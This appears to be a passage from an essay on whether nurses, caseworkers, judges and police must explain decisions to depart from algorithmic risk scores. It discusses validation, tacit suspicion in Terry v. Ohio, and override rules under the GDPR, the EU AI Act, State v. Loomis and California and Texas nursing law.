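A second doctor could help settle disagreements between a doctor and a machine even if nobody can explain any of the judgements. Suppose the first doctor and the machine each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 32 per cent of cases, and each will be right in half of these. A second doctor who is also right 80 per cent of the time can then pick the correct answer in 80 per cent of the disputed cases. The gain would be smaller if the two doctors had trained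 together and tended to make the same mistakes. It could disappear if the second doctor already knew what the first one thought.

### Whether a validated score needs no explanation

Some people defend treating staff more strictly than scores on the grounds that the scores have been tested. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on good evidence that it worked, before anyone knew how. If accurate scores are like aspirin, a hospital can use them without understanding them, whereas a nurse's hunch has not been tested.

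This argument supports distinguishing tested judgements from untested ones, rather than machines from people. A nurse's judgements can be checked against outcomes just as an algorithm's can. A hospital that accepts unexplained scores because they are accurate has no principled reason to reject a nurse's unexplained worries if they have proved equally accurate. It also should not accept unexplained scores from a new model that nobody has tested on the hospital's own patients.

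Calling a score "validated" can also mislead, because a test shows only how well the score predicted a particular outcome in a particular place and period. The sepsis model that did so poorly in Michigan was already in wide use elsewhere. A model that accurately predicts removals from home may predict injuries less well. Even a score that has passed every relevant test can be wrong about a child who has been matched to someone else's records. These are all reasons to let staff object, although staff could put most of these objections into words.

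Professionals tend to overlook one argument in favour of the score. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish a model that is "inscrutable", because nobody can follow its rules, from one that is "nonintuitive", because its rules are clear but nobody can see why they should hold. People can use intuition to recognise rules that are obviously sensible or absurd. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds real patterns that nobody would have imagined, and these will look strange to a professional. A caseworker's feeling that a score makes no sense is therefore weak evidence against it, and deserves less weight than her feeling that a particular child is in danger.

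Selbst and Barocas suggest that builders should justify such a model by documenting how they made it, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Professionals can also give this kind of justification more easily than an explanation. A nurse may be unable to explain her worry, but she can show that she examined the patient twice, read the chart and asked a colleague to look.

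Accuracy also doesn't settle what an agency owes to the people it makes decisions about. A family can accept that a score is accurate and still want to know why it is being investigated. Selbst and Barocas discuss three reasons for giving people explanations. Explaining a decision respects their ability to understand and respond, may show them what they could change or correct, and lets others judge whether the basis for the decision was acceptable.

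### The detective who couldn't say what caught his eye

American law has dealt with unexplained professional suspicion for more than half a century. In 1963, Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective who had been a policeman for 39 years, noticed two men on a street corner. He later testified that they "didn't look right", but he couldn't say exactly what had first drawn his attention. He watched them take turns walking past a shop, looking in the window and coming back, about a dozen times in all, and then talk to a third man. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he patted down one of them, John Terry, and found a pistol.

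In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a police officer's search and allowed police to stop and frisk people on less evidence than an arrest requires. But it held that the officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts". A court may consider what an experienced officer would infer from those facts, but a suspicion or "hunch" without such facts isn't enough.

McFadden's first impression would have failed this test. The Court could approve of his actions because he used the impression to decide where to look, and what he then saw supplied the facts. A caseworker who doubts a low score but can't explain why can do the same by visiting the school before she asks for an investigation.

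The Court later made some allowance for tacit knowledge. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a border patrol agent had stopped a minivan partly because the driver looked stiff and the children in the back waved in an oddly mechanical way. A lower court considered the agent's ten observations one at a time and dismissed most of them as innocent. The Supreme Court reversed because the observations had to be judged together, in light of the agent's training. Polanyi would have agreed that clues lose their force when considered separately, but the agent still had to list them.

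Requiring reasons doesn't guarantee good ones. New York police officers recorded their grounds for street stops on a tick-box form that included the option "furtive movements". In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge noted that officers had frisked people about 2.3 million times between 2004 and 2012 and found a weapon in 1.5 per cent of cases. They seized weapons in 1.0 per cent of stops of Black people and 1.4 per cent of stops of white people. These results showed that the officers' reasons were weak, which was not clear from the forms alone.

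### Protection from prejudice

Nour's conviction about her host and a racist officer's conviction about a young Black man can feel the same to those who hold them, and neither person can say where the feeling came from. But the officer has the power to act on his, and someone else suffers if he is wrong. This is the best argument for requiring officials to explain their judgements, even though nobody would require that of a dinner guest.

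Reasons offer some protection because reviewers can compare them. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits a person to treating similar cases alike. If a caseworker closes a white family's case because a social worker already visits, a reviewer can check whether she closes Black families' cases on the same ground. If she gives no reason, the reviewer can't make that check, but can still compare how often she closes each group's cases and what happens afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues warn that stated reasons can conceal a motive that even the decision-maker doesn't recognise, which is a problem for both methods of review.

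The argument applies most strongly when an override places a burden on someone. If a judge jails a defendant with a low risk score, the defendant is entitled to know why. Releasing a defendant with a high score places no such burden on the defendant, though a future victim may have cause to complain. Blame creates roughly the opposite pressure, because staff feel most need to explain overrides that lower the assessed risk. In child protection, an override can harm a family by causing a needless investigation or harm a child by preventing a necessary one.

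### European rules on scores and human review

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and authorisation by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Police forces come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

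European data protection authorities have said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

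Together, these rules indirectly protect the power to depart from a score, because an organisation that wants its decisions to count as human must leave staff really free to disagree. The rules don't require anyone to give reasons for departing. But it may be hard to prove that staff are free, because a high rate of agreement with the score is as ambiguous as it was for VioGén.

The GDPR's requirements to give reasons apply to the algorithmic score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough.

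Public agencies owe explanations under older rules as well. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, argues that agencies using AI should keep the standard of explanation that already applies to human officials. The agency would remain fully responsible for the decision, however it was made, and people could question it in ordinary language. Under this approach, neither a risk score nor an official's intuition would be an adequate explanation to give a family.

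The EU's AI Act deals with overrides more directly. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act classes police assessments of a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime as high-risk, so it could cover a future version of VioGén if that version meets the legal definition of an AI system.

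These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects the power to override a risk score and does not require reasons for doing so. But it does not stop an employer from requiring a written justification for every override, or from holding a mistaken override against the employee. A police officer who is able to reverse a score could therefore still be afraid to do so.

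### American judges and nurses

In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges who use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, must explain which other factors independently support their decision. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge considered his COMPAS results, and he objected that the tool relied on statistics about other people. As Solove and Matsumi relate, the court rejected his challenge and held that the tool merely gave the judge "more complete information", but it also ruled that COMPAS must not determine a sentence.

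*State v. Loomis* therefore protects a judge's power to depart from a risk score and requires an explanation from judges who rely on one. A judge who rejects a score must still give reasons for the sentence, as judges must in any case. Solove and Matsumi doubt that people and machines work together as smoothly as the court assumed, and a judge swayed by a score can probably find other factors to cite. Even so, the ruling shows that a legal system can choose whether to demand an explanation for following a score or for departing from it.

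Nurses have less protection than judges. National Nurses United, the union that surveyed its members about algorithms, published a bill of rights on AI in 2024 that includes a right to exercise professional judgement. The document has no legal force, although a hospital can agree to similar terms in a contract. American states' general rules on nurses' professional duty apply whether an instruction comes from a manager or from software.

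California's rules require registered nurses to advocate for their patients, which includes trying to change decisions that are against a patient's interests. A nurse like Melissa Beebe, who doubted a sepsis alert, therefore has a duty to speak up, but the rules don't give her the power to cancel the alert. She is unlikely to persuade a doctor to change a decision without giving some reason for her doubt.

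California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, protects human judgement in health insurance. Insurers may not let software deny treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision and may depart from the software. If treatment is refused, the insurer must give clinical reasons. The Act doesn't cover a bedside nurse who disagrees with her hospital's warning system.

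Texas comes closer to protecting her. Under its "safe harbor" law, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would breach her duty to a patient can ask for a review by a committee of nurses. If she follows the procedure, her employer may not punish her for asking, and the state's nursing board may not discipline her for carrying out the assignment while the committee considers it. She could use this if a computed acuity score left her with more patients than she thought safe. But the law doesn't let her change the score, and it requires her to give reasons. She must make the request in writing at the time, with a brief explanation, and give a fuller account before she leaves work.
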